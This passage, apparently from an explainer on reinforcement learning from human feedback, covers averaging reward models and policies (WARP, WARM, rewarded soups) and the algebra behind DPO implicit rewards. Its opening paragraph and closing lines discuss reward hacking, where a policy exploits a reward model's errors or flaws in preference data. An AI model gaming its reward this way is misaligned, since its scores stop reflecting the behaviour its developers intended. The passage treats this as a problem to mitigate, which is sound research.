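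Reward hacking is another reason to combine rewards before training. A policy trained on a single reward model gets the full reward for exploiting that model's errors, whereas a second reward model may score the same output lower and reduce the combined reward. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, a policy trained only for factual accuracy moved away from its starting point so fast that they had to stop training early. Policies trained on a mixture of rewards with 60% or 80% of the weight on factual accuracy were more stable and ended up more accurate. Averaging policies afterwards can't repair a run that has already gone wrong. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) adds that if the specialist policies differ too much, their average may do poorly on every objective.

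A developer can also average policies trained on the same reward. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) did this to get a higher reward for a given KL divergence, not to balance objectives. They then mixed the averaged policy with its starting model, which lowers both the reward and the KL divergence. The same operation failed for text-to-image reward models, but in *WARP* the starting model and the policy do the same job with the same kind of output layer.

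### What happens when the policy is the reward model

Ramé and colleagues remark that averaging the weights of policies trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, is theoretically equivalent to averaging the weights of reward models. To see why, start from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β. The best possible policy for a reward r is

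$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry loss compares two responses. DPO trains the policy with the first term, called the implicit reward, as the score in that loss. If β is 0.1 and the policy is eight times as likely as the starting model to write a response, the implicit reward is 0.21.

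The policy and its implicit reward model are therefore the same network. Averaging the weights θ₁ to θ_M of several DPO policies gives one policy with weights θ̄, and its implicit reward is

$$r_{\bar\theta}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\bar\theta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \bar\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i$$

In this sense the equivalence is exact, provided that all the policies use the same β and starting model. But it concerns the weights and not the scores. The mean of the implicit rewards is

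$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\theta_i}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \log \frac{\big(\prod_{i=1}^{M} \pi_{\theta_i}(y \mid x)\big)^{1/M}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which corresponds to the geometric mean of the policies' probabilities. Suppose one policy is eight times as likely as the starting model to write a response, and another is twice as likely. The mean implicit reward corresponds to a ratio of 4, the geometric mean of 8 and 2. The policy with averaged weights will be near 4 if the logarithm of the probability changes almost linearly between the two networks, but nothing guarantees it. The difference is the same as that between a weight-averaged reward model and a prediction ensemble.

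This algebra also applies to rewarded soups. If each policy were optimal for its own reward, their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1, would be optimal for the mean reward. Averaging the policies' weights approximates that optimal policy and takes little compute.

Despite this equivalence, DPO policies might not gain everything that WARM offers. The main evidence for WARM is that it delays overoptimization during reinforcement learning, but averaging DPO policies produces a finished policy, with no reinforcement learning afterward. Ramé and colleagues note that DPO policies still tend to exploit flaws in the preference data, so they need very small learning rates and few training steps. Those settings should also keep the policies close together, which makes averaging them safer.
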